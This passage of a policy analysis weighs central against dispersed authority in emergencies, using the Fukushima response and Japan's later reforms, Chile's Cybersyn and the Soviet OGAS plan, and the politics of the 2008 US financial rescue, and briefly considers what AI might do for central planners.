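| Diet | It disrupted the chain of command and helped make the accident worse. | It made TEPCO more likely to obey than to take responsibility. |
| Government | Tokyo should not have led the work at the plant from the start, though its advice changed little there. | It was a practical answer to early confusion, but not a model. |
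| Private | It almost always had no effect or caused needless confusion and stress. | It did some good, as did refusing a withdrawal. |

Each inquiry had a possible bias. Kan's cabinet created the government's committee, and the opposition parties pushed for the Diet's commission partly because they distrusted that committee. The private commission could not interview TEPCO's top executives. But the Diet's commission found that the two most famous examples of interference, Kan's visit and the seawater confusion, did not affect the work at the plant. It had stronger evidence that the extra line of communication between Kan's office and TEPCO did harm, because it added to the demands on people who were already overwhelmed. The claim that Kan rescued the response depends on whether TEPCO would otherwise have left, which nobody has been able to establish.

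The Diet's commission thought the prime minister should have left the reactors to TEPCO and mobilized the whole country to support it. The plant badly needed this support. Workers took batteries from cars to run its instruments. Other plants sent 950 radiation alarms, but these went unused, partly because they came without the right chargers. As a result, only the leader of each work group wore an alarm until the end of March. Kobayashi (2026), in *The Logistics of Responding to a Nuclear Emergency*, calls the accident "a defeat of logistics" and contrasts it with Daini and another coastal plant, Onagawa, where good logistics and shared information helped prevent a disaster.

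### Relief for the tsunami coast

The tsunami relief had a clearer division of work. Kan ordered the Self-Defense Forces, Japan's military, to send about 100,000 people, more than 40 percent of their strength. On March 14, one general took command of the ground, naval and air units in the northeast, forming Japan's first joint task force of this kind for a disaster. The forces rescued about 19,000 people, many of them before the joint command existed, so the command probably helped more with the later work of moving supplies, clearing roads and searching for the dead.

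Local governments also needed staff. In Otsuchi the tsunami killed the mayor and dozens of town employees, leaving few people to run shelters, issue documents or say what the town needed. On March 13 seven prefectures in and around the Kansai region, which includes Osaka, divided up the work of helping the three worst-hit prefectures. Hyogo, Tottori and Tokushima helped Miyagi, for example. The city of Nagoya later helped Rikuzentakata, which had lost about a quarter of its staff, in much the same way. The helpers could send experienced officials and build up knowledge of one place without asking the national government to approve each request.

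This was close to a polycentric response, because the helpers had their own authority and agreed on who would go where. It worked partly because western Japan had escaped the disaster. But because the helpers were volunteers, a stricken town could be left without a partner and have nobody to complain to.

At the reactors, soldiers, police and firefighters tried to spray water on the overheating fuel from the same few approaches. They had separate chains of command, and on March 20 the government told the Self-Defense Forces to coordinate them on site. Because the crews were sharing one cramped and radioactive site, they needed a common commander far more than two prefectures helping different towns did. *First Responders and U.S. Military Support Responders* (Isobe, 2026) examines the government's directives and the support from American forces.

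The case therefore supports central direction of military transport, supplies that cross prefectures and joint work at one site. It also supports giving the national government the power to stop a withdrawal, because a company that abandons its reactors puts millions of other people at risk. Local discretion worked better for valves and pumps, the first evacuation order and perhaps iodine tablets. Forecasts involved both levels, since only the national government could produce them but towns needed them to make their own decisions. The plant presented Perrow's dilemma, and the government's committee proposed that the operator act first and the government overrule it only if its response is inadequate. That rule is sensible, but it requires a regulator who can judge whether the response is adequate, which Kan lacked in 2011.

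### Reforms and the Noto earthquake

Japan created that regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, in September 2012. It is legally independent and, unlike its predecessor, is not part of the ministry that promotes nuclear power. A change in the law also stopped the prime minister from overriding its technical judgments about plant safety, so a future prime minister should not be the one to decide whether to cool a reactor with seawater. The utilities set up a shared support center with robots and trained crews.

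Other reforms moved decisions closer to residents. Prefectures now distribute iodine tablets in advance to people living within about 5 km of a plant. In 2014 the Authority decided to base evacuations on plant conditions and measured radiation instead of SPEEDI forecasts, but in 2016 the government let prefectures use such forecasts on their own responsibility. The *Basic Disaster Management Plan* (2024) leaves the detailed nuclear plans to local governments, with support from the national government.

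The central government also gained powers. Since 2012 it has been able to send supplies to a disaster area without waiting for a request. A June 2024 law, which many local politicians opposed, lets the cabinet give local governments binding instructions in a grave emergency that no other law covers. COVID-19 was a main reason for the law. The Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022), a ten-year follow-up to the private inquiry, thought the pandemic had exposed the same basic weaknesses in crisis leadership, even though a different party was in power.

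The Noto Peninsula earthquake of January 1, 2024, tested some of these changes. It killed more than 200 people directly, and hundreds more died later from indirect causes. The armed forces formed a joint task force the next day, whereas in 2011 they had formed one on the fourth day. The national government sent supplies without waiting for requests. Under a system created in 2018, it also assigned prefectures and large cities to help particular towns, so the towns no longer depended on finding one that would volunteer.

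Landslides had blocked the few roads into the peninsula, and more than 3,000 people were cut off at the peak. The task force could call on as many as 10,000 soldiers, but only about 1,000 were at work there on the second day and 2,000 on the third. Critics accused the government of sending them too slowly, while the government answered that the roads could not carry more. The blocked roads also left supplies piled up in the prefecture's capital. The governor asked volunteers to stay away so that emergency vehicles could get through, and people still disagree about whether that saved time or deprived isolated villages of help.

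The earthquake also showed what could happen if another nuclear accident followed a natural disaster. The Shika plant, on the same peninsula, had not operated since 2011 and suffered no serious accident. But some radiation monitors around it stopped sending data, and the earthquake blocked most of the main evacuation routes and destroyed many houses where residents might have had to shelter. The Authority's independence would have helped little with these problems. The government has since planned a separate disaster management agency, somewhat like the American-style agency that the private commission recommended in 2012. It could prepare transport and supplies better than a temporary headquarters can, but it would still have to send them along the same few roads.

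## Whether computers can give the center enough information: Cybersyn and OGAS

Faster computers would not have made Japan's SPEEDI forecasts more useful in 2011, because the problems were missing measurements and unclear responsibility. Yet some economists have argued that governments are ignorant mainly because they lack data and computing power, and that better machines will eventually fix this. If they are right, the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot gets weaker every year.

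### Lange's equations

The Polish economist Oskar Lange expressed this view in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). Thirty years earlier, he had answered Hayek and Lionel Robbins, who thought a socialist government could never solve the thousands of simultaneous equations it would need to set prices. Lange proposed that planners use trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus until supply matched demand. By 1967 he thought a computer could solve the equations, and asked "So what's the trouble?" in a passage that Mises Wire's *Allende’s Central Planning Machine* quotes.

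Planners can write such equations for quantities as well as prices. Suppose a country wants 170 tons of steel and 200 tons of coal for final use. Making a ton of steel takes half a ton of coal, and mining a ton of coal takes a tenth of a ton of steel. If *s* and *c* are the total amounts of steel and coal to produce, then

*s* = 170 + 0.1*c* and *c* = 200 + 0.5*s*.

The answer is 200 tons of steel and 300 of coal. A computer can find it by repeated correction. It starts with 170 and 200, adds the inputs those amounts require, and gets 190 and 285. The next round gives 198.5 and 295, and the one after that 199.5 and 299.25.

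This method works on a huge scale because most products need only a few others as inputs. With ten million products, a hundred inputs for each and fifty rounds, it takes 50 billion multiplications. A computer that does a billion a second finishes in under a minute. Cockshott and Cottrell (2007) defend planning in *Against Hayek* partly by arguing that computers can solve millions of such equations.

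Now suppose the managers of the steelworks want a private reserve, so they report that a ton of steel takes 0.8 tons of coal. The computer solves the new equations just as fast. The plan now calls for 365 tons of coal instead of 300, and the steelworks ends up with about 62 tons it doesn't need.

Lange did not discuss false reports, but he was more cautious than his famous question suggests. He thought some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and he expected consumers to go on buying goods in markets, where their purchases would confirm or refute the computer's forecasts. He valued computers most for long-term planning, because today's prices give little information about an economy that new investment will change.

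### How Cybersyn worked

Mises Wire links Lange's idea to Chile's Project Cybersyn, but Cybersyn was much more modest. The socialist Salvador Allende became president in November 1970, and by the end of 1971 his government had taken over the major mining firms and 68 other private companies. Medina (2006), in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation*, reports that fewer than a quarter of the firms taken over in the first year had been on the government's list of planned takeovers. Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes. Production statistics took about six months to collect, so officials knew little about the industries they now ran.

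Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer at the state development corporation, CORFO, asked Stafford Beer for help. Beer was a British consultant who applied cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, to the management of companies. Allende told him that the system should be decentralizing and should let workers take part. The design had four components:

- Cybernet was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over telephone lines and similar channels. Medina, in *Project Cybersyn*, an article adapted from her 2011 book, recounts that the team found 400 machines in storage. Firms could send figures once a day.
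- Cyberstride was statistical software that ran on the one mainframe computer available. Engineers chose about five indicators for each factory, such as its use of raw materials or the share of workers absent. The software discarded normal figures and flagged those that suggested a real change.
- CHECO was a simulator on which officials could test economic policies. It never got past the experimental stage.
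- The operations room had seven chairs facing screens that displayed the results. The team finished a prototype in late December 1972, but it never came into regular use.

Beer wanted to avoid overloading the center with figures. In his design, a warning went first to the manager of the affected firm, who had a set time to deal with it as he saw fit. If the trouble persisted, the warning went to the committee for that industry, then to CORFO's general management, and finally to its most senior officials.

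Suppose 100 firms each send five figures a day and 4 percent of the figures look abnormal, producing 20 warnings. If managers resolve 80 percent of them before a deadline, four reach the industry committees. If the committees resolve half of those in time, two reach CORFO's general management. This is Galbraith's principle of sending only exceptions upward, with a deadline added. If managers had only an hour, nearly all 20 warnings would reach the committees, but if they had a month, the committees might learn of a failing factory too late. Beer called the choice of this period "designing freedom". The center delegated this freedom, since its engineers set the limits and could change them.

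In practice, the firms did not get their head start. Isaquino Benadof, who led the Chilean programmers, told Medina that his office sent results to CORFO without notifying the firms' managers. The statistician Cosma Shalizi's notes, *Project Cybersyn* (2022), cite a slightly different account in Medina's book, in which staff alerted the firm, CORFO's telex room and the project's director at the same time. On either account, nothing in the system prevented the center from seeing the results early.

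The warnings were also slow. The first mainframe took more than 48 hours to return results, so the team moved to a less busy one. Shalizi judges that the software still failed to catch problems early. That gave managers little reason to send their figures, and the team had to keep reminding them. By May 1973 the system covered, to some degree, about 27 percent of nationalized firms, which earned half the sector's revenue. At one appliance maker, work on Cybersyn stopped when a sympathetic manager left.

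The telex network greatly improved data collection. After October 1972, CORFO used it to compile a daily report for the president on production, transport and points of crisis, from data only several days old.

### The truck owners' strike

In October 1972, truck owners began a national strike, and shopkeepers, bank clerks and professional associations joined them to shut down the economy. Flores set up an emergency center at CORFO, where about 20 telex machines ran at once. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day. Officials used the messages to learn which roads were open and where their trucks were, then sent fuel and raw materials to the places that most needed them. Medina concludes that the network helped the government survive.

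Retellings have exaggerated the story. Americas Quarterly describes 50,000 trucks blockading the streets of Santiago while the government guided a fleet of 200 into the city. Medina's figure of 200 loyal trucks comes from a 2003 interview with Gustavo Silva, a former energy official at CORFO. He may well have been right, but he was recalling events from three decades earlier.

The strike ended in a political compromise, and Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet, though some versions of the story also imply that the network broke the strike. Shalizi thinks the network gave Allende more time and a better bargaining position. The famous operations room was still unfinished, so nobody can have directed the trucks from it. As far as Shalizi can tell, the officials didn't use the statistical software either, and telegrams would have served them just as well, because the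 network helped by letting people write to one another quickly.

Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure the effect using monthly data for twenty industries and a model of how badly the loss of trucking should have hurt each one. The strike cut total industrial output by roughly 9 percent. Four industries that the government had prioritized beat the model's predictions by an average of 17 index points. But a gap that large between four industries and the rest appears about one time in ten when the four are picked at random, so the result could be luck.

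Edwards also found that the protection was concentrated in industries with state-owned firms, simple supply chains and military help with distribution, so the effect of the telex is hard to separate from that of the military help. In food and beverages, where the need for coordination was greatest, priority status brought no measurable protection.

Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the whole project "a masterful branding effort". That description fits the operations room, whose designers drew its charts by hand, but it undervalues the telex network. When the opposition staged a second truck strike in August 1973, officials again used the network to find trucks and open roads, though it could not prevent attacks on the vehicles that kept running. By then Flores had concluded that Cybersyn could do little about inflation, hoarding or the lack of foreign credit. The military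 coup of September 11 ended both the government and the project.

### OGAS and the ministries

Soviet planners had a more ambitious scheme that was much closer to Lange's. In 1962 the computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed a national network known by its Russian initials as OGAS. It would have had one computing center in Moscow, up to 200 in other major cities and up to 20,000 terminals in factories and other important places. According to Benjamin Peters's CIRSD essay *The Soviet InterNyet*, Glushkov meant to keep state plans instead of market prices but use computer models to make planning faster and smarter. He may also have wanted electronic money.

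American officials took such ideas seriously. A White House memo of October 1962, quoted in Gerovitch's *InterNyet* (2008), warned that the Soviet commitment to cybernetics would bring "a tremendous advantage".

OGAS would have been expensive, but Glushkov expected it to save five times the investment of the first fifteen years, according to P2P Foundation's *OGAS*. On October 1, 1970, he asked the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, to fund it. Leonid Brezhnev, the party's leader, and Premier Aleksei Kosygin had promised their backing, according to New East Digital Archive, but the Politburo refused. The party congress of 1971 endorsed only an expansion of local information systems.

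The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, was one of the opponents of OGAS. The Central Statistical Administration was to oversee it, and he saw that as a threat to his own ministry. A similar rivalry had defeated an earlier proposal by Anatoly Kitov, which officials rejected in 1959 because the military didn't want to share information with civilian planners. Peters (2009), in *Why the Soviet Internet Failed*, blames the failures partly on unregulated competition among bureaucracies. His later book, *How Not to Network a Nation*, contrasts them with the success of ARPANET, the American forerunner of the internet, which he credits to well-managed state subsidies and collaboration.

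Poor technology mattered too. In January 1970 the Soviet Union had about 5,500 working computers, while the United States had 62,500. The Times Higher Education review of Peters's *How Not to Network a Nation* describes OGAS's design as rigid compared with ARPANET's. But hardware can't be the whole explanation, because Soviet factories made little use even of the systems they got.

A declassified CIA report found that after two decades fewer than 10 percent of Soviet enterprises had a computerized management system, and that most of these systems only processed accounting data. The report attributed this to bad equipment, scarce training and poor telephone links. It added that a working system would threaten managers' ability to control and manipulate information.

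A manager had reason to hide his factory's real capacity. Suppose it can make 120 tractors a month but the planners believe it can make 100. They set him a target of 100, he makes 104, and he collects a bonus. If a network reveals the true figure, his target becomes 120, and he loses the bonus if a single machine breaks. Ministries had a similar reason to hide their factories' capacity, because other agencies that knew it could more easily cut a ministry's budget or overrule it. So the people whose data OGAS needed stood to lose by supplying it. Because OGAS was never built, its history can't show whether the planning would have worked, but it does show why a center may never get the chance to try.

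### Which kinds of ignorance machines can cure

Faster machines have come closest to solving the computational part of the problem. They can handle far larger versions of the coal and steel plan than Lange could have imagined, provided that the recipes are fixed and someone has decided what the country wants. In an emergency, deciding what the country wants may be the harder condition to meet. A computer can instantly rank a thousand requests for generators, but only after someone has decided how important a dialysis clinic is relative to a water pump.

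Collecting data has also become much easier. Cybersyn depended on someone at each firm to send in the day's figures, whereas sensors and phones can now send data continuously. Language models can read thousands of plain-language messages, so a center no longer has to reduce a town's problems to a few numbers. That partly answers Hayek's complaint that statistics leave out details of place and quality. But disasters tend to disrupt communications, and a model could not have read reports from the Puerto Rican hospitals that had no working phones.

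It is less clear that machines can get people to report truthfully. Advocates of planning can argue that AI makes lying harder, because a program could compare every factory's claims with its electricity use, deliveries and satellite photographs of its yard. Such a program might well have found the steelworks' 62 spare tons. Skeptics can reply that the steelworks could use AI too, to write a more convincing request. People also adapt to whatever the center measures. If absences count as a sign of unrest, a manager can mark missing workers as present.

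Shalizi observes that dishonest figures would have become a problem if Cybersyn had mattered enough to give people a reason to lie. The strike was probably an easy case, because the people at both ends of the telex line wanted the government to survive. The War Production Board's metal quotas discouraged exaggerated claims of urgency without the use of a computer.

Some knowledge doesn't exist until somebody acts, so collecting more data beforehand can't supply it. A pump operator may not know what she will try until the pump fails, and an engineer may have to test a damaged bridge to find out whether it can carry a truck. Cybersyn's designers had a similar problem when the economy changed faster than their model of it. Beer later admitted that the model could not adequately represent the changes in economic management under Allende.

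The best reply for the center is that AI systems may come to do more of the work themselves. If one system ran the pumps in a thousand towns, what it learned from a failure in one could be available in the others within minutes. Human operators share what they know far more slowly, and they can't put some of it into words. But shared learning would help least with failures that no town had seen before, and compound emergencies produce many of those.

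AI could also make it harder for the center to know what is happening. In the intelligence explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, a three-day-old report will be much more out of date when it reaches the capital. Businesses and local governments that use AI will also act faster and in more complicated ways, so the center will have more to track even as its own machines improve.

### The same tools in many hands

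Better computers also help independent decision-makers. Shalizi points out that Cyberstride's software would now run easily on a phone, so each factory manager could have his own warning system. He is less sure why anyone would still send the figures to a center, unless someone there could combine them usefully, perhaps in a model of how industries supply one another.

The three regions could keep a shared list of generators and urgent sites, updated every hour. Xu's common pool needs little more than this list, and neighbors who have agreed on a rule can use it as easily as a minister can. The list would not make the Hills give up their spare generators, but it would let the other regions see if the Hills broke a promise to share them.

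In the model by Alonso and colleagues, perfect information would favor the center, but only because the model assumes that headquarters is impartial. If AI let headquarters verify every local report, headquarters could choose the best school-closing dates for both regions together, while biased local officials would still favor their own regions.

Beer worried about how Cybersyn might be used once other people controlled it. In April 1973 he warned that if they took it apart and used its tools separately, the tools "could become instruments of oppression". That same year the governments of Brazil and South Africa, both repressive, invited him to build similar systems.

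## Whether concentrated authority is captured: the 2008 financial rescue

Beer worried about rulers who would misuse his tools on purpose, but well-meaning officials can also serve the people they know. The American financial rescue of 2008 is a useful test because it gave a few officials control of hundreds of billions of dollars, and investigators later reconstructed much of what they did. The main officials were Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Timothy Geithner, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

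They gained this authority mainly because runs unfold in days and failures spread. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15. Baxter (2010) told Congress in *Factors Affecting Efforts to Limit Payments to AIG Counterparties* that money market funds and other investors held about $5 billion of Lehman's short-term debt, and that one fund's losses on that debt started a run on such funds. The insurer AIG was running out of cash at the same time and had issued about $20 billion of similar debt. Baxter was defending the New York Fed's decisions as its general counsel, but few people dispute that AIG's failure would have been dangerous.

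### From Lehman to the bank investments

In 2008, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act let the Fed lend to almost anyone in "unusual and exigent circumstances" if at least five members of its board agreed. On September 16, the Fed used this power to offer AIG up to $85 billion, without a vote in Congress, in return for nearly 80 percent of the company.

Officials trying to handle two crises at once concentrated on saving Lehman and left AIG to look for its own money, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010). They then asked JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs to arrange a private rescue, although both banks stood to gain from a public one. *Statement of Neil Barofsky* (2010) reports that the New York Fed had no other plan. When the private talks failed, it adopted the bankers' draft terms almost unchanged.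 Within days its officials realized that the interest rate of more than 11 percent could contribute to AIG's failure.

Four days after the AIG loan, Paulson sent Congress a three-page bill, the U.S. Treasury's *Legislative Proposal for Treasury Authority to Purchase Mortgage-Related Assets* (2008). It would have let him hold up to $700 billion of mortgage assets "at any one time", so he could have sold some and bought more. He could have ignored the usual rules on government contracts and waited up to three months after his first purchase to report to Congress. No court or agency could have reviewed his decisions. The Los Angeles Times' *Bailout tab* described these powers as virtually unprecedented in American history. Iafolla's *Senators Want Court Review Of Bailout* (2008) reported that Paulson told senators he accepted "strong oversight", though this apparently did not include review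 by judges.

The House rejected a revised bill on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9 percent that day. After further changes, Congress passed the Emergency Economic Stabilization Act on October 3. The act kept the $700 billion but released the money in stages and added several kinds of oversight.

Paulson had presented the law as a way to buy bad mortgage assets, but on October 14 the government announced that it would invest up to $250 billion in banks instead. The law let the secretary buy any other financial instrument if he thought it necessary and consulted the Fed chairman. Investing in a bank also strengthens it more than spending the same amount on its assets. A bank with $100 of assets and $97 of debts is insolvent if its assets lose 4 percent of their value. An investment of $3 would let it survive that loss, but buying $3 of its assets at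 their market price would leave it just as weak.

### What investors thought Geithner was worth

In November 2008 news leaked that President-elect Obama would nominate Geithner as Treasury secretary. *The value of connections in turbulent times* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) used the leak to estimate how much investors valued a firm's connection to Geithner. It measured connections in three ways: meetings between Geithner and the firm's executives while he was at the New York Fed, shared seats on nonprofit boards and similar ties, and a headquarters in New York City.

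They compared the firms' abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain that market-wide movements don't explain. If a share usually moves 1.5 times as much as the market, and it rises 15 percent when the market rises 6 percent, its abnormal return is 15 − 1.5 × 6 = 6 percent. Connected firms' abnormal returns were about 6 percentage points higher than those of other financial firms after the first full day of trading, and about 12 points higher after ten days.

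Citigroup received another bailout the same weekend, so Acemoglu and colleagues also ran their tests without Citigroup and the firms whose shares moved most closely with it. The effect remained, but the tests with controls included only twelve firms whose executives had met Geithner and eight with personal ties to him. A few firms probably account for most of the effect. In one test, three firms with more than two meetings gained about 19 percent relative to similar firms, while nine with one or two meetings gained about 4 percent, a difference from similar firms that could have been chance.

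In January 2009 a Senate committee disclosed that Geithner had failed to pay more than $34,000 in taxes, which put his confirmation in doubt. Shares of firms that had met him underperformed others by about 8 percentage points over four days, then recovered somewhat as his confirmation began to look safe. These results were less precise, and often not significant, with controls added. Connected firms had not gained from earlier events such as the AIG loan. Goldman Sachs had not gained either when President Bush nominated its chief executive, Paulson, in calmer times.

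Acemoglu and colleagues found bribery and hopes of a lucrative job implausible as explanations. They think investors expected a Treasury secretary in a crisis to take calls from people he knew and to hire them. Geithner filled his senior posts largely with people he already knew, many of them from Wall Street. But connected firms were no more profitable than others in 2009 and 2010. The share prices are evidence of what investors believed, and the hiring is evidence that Geithner relied on familiar experts, but neither shows that the Treasury favored the connected firms. Investors may still have been right, because a connection might have been valuable only in a deeper crash, which did not happen.

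### Political ties and bank investments

The Treasury's decisions are better evidence of capture than investors' expectations. Duchin and Sosyura (2011), in *The Politics of Government Investment*, studied 529 publicly traded firms that were eligible for the bank investments, excluding the very large firms in the first round. Of these, 424 applied and 337 won approval. The table compares applicants with and without certain political ties. The last column shows the estimated effect of those ties after allowing for size, financial health and other factors.

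| Tie | Approved with the tie | Approved without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A director who was working or had worked at the Treasury or a banking regulator | 86.0% | 76.6% | 9.1 points |
| Headquarters in the district of a member of a key House finance subcommittee | 85.3% | 77.6% | 6.3 points |
| Lobbying on banking, finance or bankruptcy | 91.7% | 79.3% | 7.6 points for a typical (one standard deviation) increase in spending |

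To check whether connected firms were better candidates in some way the data didn't capture, Duchin and Sosyura tested ties that were unlikely to bring influence, such as directors who had left before the program began and contributions to candidates who lost. These had little effect on approvals. If connections had instead given officials better information about firms' prospects, connected recipients should have done better afterward. But the quarterly stock returns of the most connected 25% of recipients fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to those of the least connected 25%.

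This looks more like capture, though on a modest scale. If about 30 percent of applicants had a connected director, as in the whole sample, nine points would amount to about a dozen extra approvals. The median investment was $32 million. The regulators' ratings of each bank were confidential, so Duchin and Sosyura estimated financial health from public figures.

The study is also weak evidence against concentrated authority in particular, because the Treasury decided only after a bank had applied to whichever of four federal regulators supervised it. Some of the influence also came through Congress. OneUnited, a Boston bank that was short of capital, received about $12 million that December. Barney Frank, who headed the House Financial Services Committee, acknowledged that he had put a provision into the law to help the bank and had recommended it to regulators. *Political Borders and Bank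 Lending in Post-Crisis America* reports a similar pattern in how banks used the money. Recipients increased mortgage and small-business lending by 23 to 60 percent more in their home representative's district than elsewhere.

Favoritism doesn't mean the program failed. Li (2013) also found that connected banks were more likely to receive money, but concluded that the investments significantly increased lending. Earlier work by Duchin and Sosyura found little effect on lending and a significant rise in risk-taking.

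### Paying AIG's counterparties in full

The most disputed decision concerned the banks that had bought credit default swaps, which are insurance-like contracts, on mortgage securities from AIG. As the securities lost value, AIG had to give the banks cash as collateral. AIG (2009) listed $22.4 billion of such payments after the rescue began. By early November the company had drawn about $61 billion of the $85 billion the Fed had made available.

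To stop the drain, the New York Fed set up a company, Maiden Lane III, to buy the securities from banks that agreed to cancel the swaps. It paid the banks about $27 billion, roughly the market value, and they kept $35 billion of collateral, so in total they received about $62 billion, the securities' full face value.

Barofsky's office audited these payments. Congress had created his post, special inspector general for the rescue, in the October law. New York Fed executives had telephoned eight of the largest banks over two days to ask for discounts. Only UBS offered one, of 2 percent, on the condition that the others agreed. Because the New York Fed had decided to treat all the banks equally, any one of them could block a discount. Even 2 percent from all the banks would have saved about $1.2 billion. Weeks earlier, the Treasury and the Fed had used their full authority as regulators to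 persuade nine large banks to accept $125 billion, but neither Bernanke nor Geithner took part in the negotiations over discounts.

Baxter replied that the New York Fed had little time and little bargaining power. AIG was due to announce a loss of about $25 billion on November 10. Without a deal by then, its credit rating would fall and it would have to post more collateral. Nobody would have believed a threat to let AIG fail after the government had just saved it. Baxter also thought it would be an abuse of power to threaten banks with regulatory action to win a commercial negotiation.

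Baxter added that the banks were already well protected, because they would have kept both the collateral and the securities if AIG had gone bankrupt. Goldman Sachs said that it had bought outside protection, owed its own clients full payment, and would have had to bear any discount as a loss. Baxter's argument about protection is weaker than it looks, because much of the collateral had come from the public loan, and the securities might have been hard to sell after AIG collapsed. His point about regulatory threats is stronger, because people who fear capture should want officials to follow rules even when breaking them would save money.

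Geithner denied that helping the banks was a relevant consideration in the AIG decisions. Barofsky did not establish otherwise, but he observed that the decisions sent the banks tens of billions of dollars they probably would not have received in a bankruptcy. The Congressional Oversight Panel blamed part of the problem on the small circle of people involved. Lawyers who had represented the banks in the private talks went to work for the Fed within minutes, and everyone in the rescue had the outlook of a banker or a banking regulator. This is consistent with officials honestly relying on experts they knew, but it also gave the banks access that taxpayers lacked, so the payments may be a case of capture without corruption.

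### What repayment leaves out

The panic ended, and the government got most of its money back. The Treasury put $205 billion into its main bank investment program and got back more than that. For AIG, the Congressional Research Service's *Government Assistance for AIG* (2013) reports gains of $35.6 billion on the Fed's assistance and a loss of $12.5 billion on the Treasury's, a net gain of about $23 billion. The Congressional Budget Office had expected in 2010 that taxpayers would lose $36 billion on AIG, so some of the early criticism was too pessimistic.

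A profit doesn't show that the terms were fair. Suppose the Treasury invests $100 with a 90 percent chance of getting back $105 and a 10 percent chance of getting back $40. On average it will get back $98.50, yet nine times out of ten the investment will look like a success. The banks paid the Treasury a 5 percent dividend for the first five years. In September 2008 Warren Buffett's company had demanded 10 percent from Goldman Sachs, along with much more generous rights to buy its shares. Goldman was probably a safer investment by late October, but largely because the government now stood behind it.

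The repayment figures also leave out the rescue's effect on what creditors expect. In June 2010 AIG's credit rating was five levels higher than it would have been without access to government money, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel. Creditors who expect another rescue will lend to large firms at lower interest rates and watch them less carefully. But the figures also leave out the harm that a longer panic would have done to people who never owned bank shares, and this may well be the larger omission.

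It is harder to judge whether a slower body would have failed. No legislature could have dealt with AIG overnight. But Congress passed the $700 billion law in only about two weeks, even after first rejecting it, and the delay improved the law. The Panel rejected the officials' claim that they had faced a "binary choice" between letting AIG fail and paying everyone in full. It thought they would have had more choices if they had started earlier, though it admitted that a private rescue might have been impossible.

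### Were dispersed regulators less captured?

Before the crisis, financial regulation was divided among many agencies. State officials supervised AIG's insurance companies, while the federal Office of Thrift Supervision was responsible for the group as a whole. The unit that sold the swaps had no regulator of its own.

This arrangement gave banks some choice of regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the firms it supervised, and one savings bank, Washington Mutual, paid more than a tenth of them. In 2007 Countrywide, a giant mortgage lender, changed its legal form so that this office would supervise it instead of a rival agency. Elinor Ostrom thought it useful that residents could leave a badly run town, but when banks can leave a strict regulator, the same freedom gives regulators a reason to be lenient. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, and Congress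 later abolished the office.

Dispersed authority worked better where several authorities could act against the same lender. Some states passed laws against abusive mortgages in the early 2000s, but in 2004 the federal regulator of national banks ruled that many such laws did not apply to those banks. The state laws might not have prevented the crisis, but in this case a more central authority stopped local ones that were trying to restrain lenders.

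Legislators were open to influence too. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research showing that members of Congress who had received larger contributions from the financial industry were more likely to support the 2008 law. So dividing authority does not prevent capture by itself. It helps more if the regulated firm can't choose its supervisor.

### Checks on the rescue and on emergency lending

Congress removed the bar on court review from Paulson's bill. Judges could therefore overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions, though the law limited their power to halt a purchase in advance. The Treasury got $250 billion at once and another $100 billion when the president certified the need. Congress could vote to block the last $350 billion, but the Senate declined in January 2009. The law also limited some executives' pay and required the government to receive a stake in firms it helped. An analysis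 published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2008) noted that the secretary had broad authority to manage conflicts of interest among the private asset managers he hired.

Several bodies had to monitor the program, including GAO, the Panel and the special inspector general. An oversight board also reviewed it, but Paulson and Bernanke both sat on that board. Most of this scrutiny came late. The Senate confirmed Barofsky as special inspector general in December 2008, after the Treasury had promised the largest banks their $125 billion and the New York Fed had agreed to pay AIG's counterparties in full.

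Late scrutiny still had some effect. The Fed had refused to name AIG's counterparties, saying that disclosure could endanger the company and the markets. AIG published the names in March 2009 under pressure from Congress and the public, and Barofsky found no sign of harm. Auditors also recorded outside inquiries about 56 firms' applications for Treasury investment. The Treasury restricted contacts with lobbyists about such applications in January 2009, but it had already approved many of them.

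In 2010 Congress narrowed section 13(3). The Fed can no longer use the section to save a single failing company or lend to an insolvent one. It must lend through programs with broad eligibility, get the Treasury secretary's approval first, and report to Congress within seven days. A 2015 rule requires at least five firms to be eligible for each program. Directors who represent banks also lost their vote in choosing the presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks, including New York's.

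Congress also let the government take over a failing large financial company and impose losses on its creditors, a power Baxter said the New York Fed had badly needed. Without that power, a ban on loans like AIG's might have left bankruptcy as the only option. The new approval rule makes an elected president's appointee answerable for emergency loans, but it also gives a veto to one official whom banks can lobby.

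The limits have not prevented fast action. The Fed opened several lending programs within days in March 2020, when the pandemic shook financial markets. Two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it announced another. Any bank with eligible bonds could borrow against their face value, even if their market value was lower. Officials did not choose the borrowers, but the terms most helped banks with the largest losses on their bonds.

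## Whether emergency authority is handed back: the European Union and the wider record

After 2010 the Federal Reserve had less legal power to rescue a single company than before the financial crisis, so emergency authority can shrink after a crisis. Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises usually have the opposite effect. He studied the United States from the 1890s to the 1980s and described a ratchet with five stages: normal government, rapid expansion, a peak, a partial retreat, and a new normal in which government is larger than it would have been without the crisis.

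The last part of that definition is the hardest to test. Suppose an agency has 100 employees and has been adding two a year. In a crisis it grows to 180, and five years after the crisis began it has 130. That is 30 more than before, but the agency would have added 10 of them anyway at its earlier rate, so the ratchet accounts for only 20. A fair test therefore requires the staffing level before the crisis, at the peak and well afterward, along with an estimate of the earlier trend.

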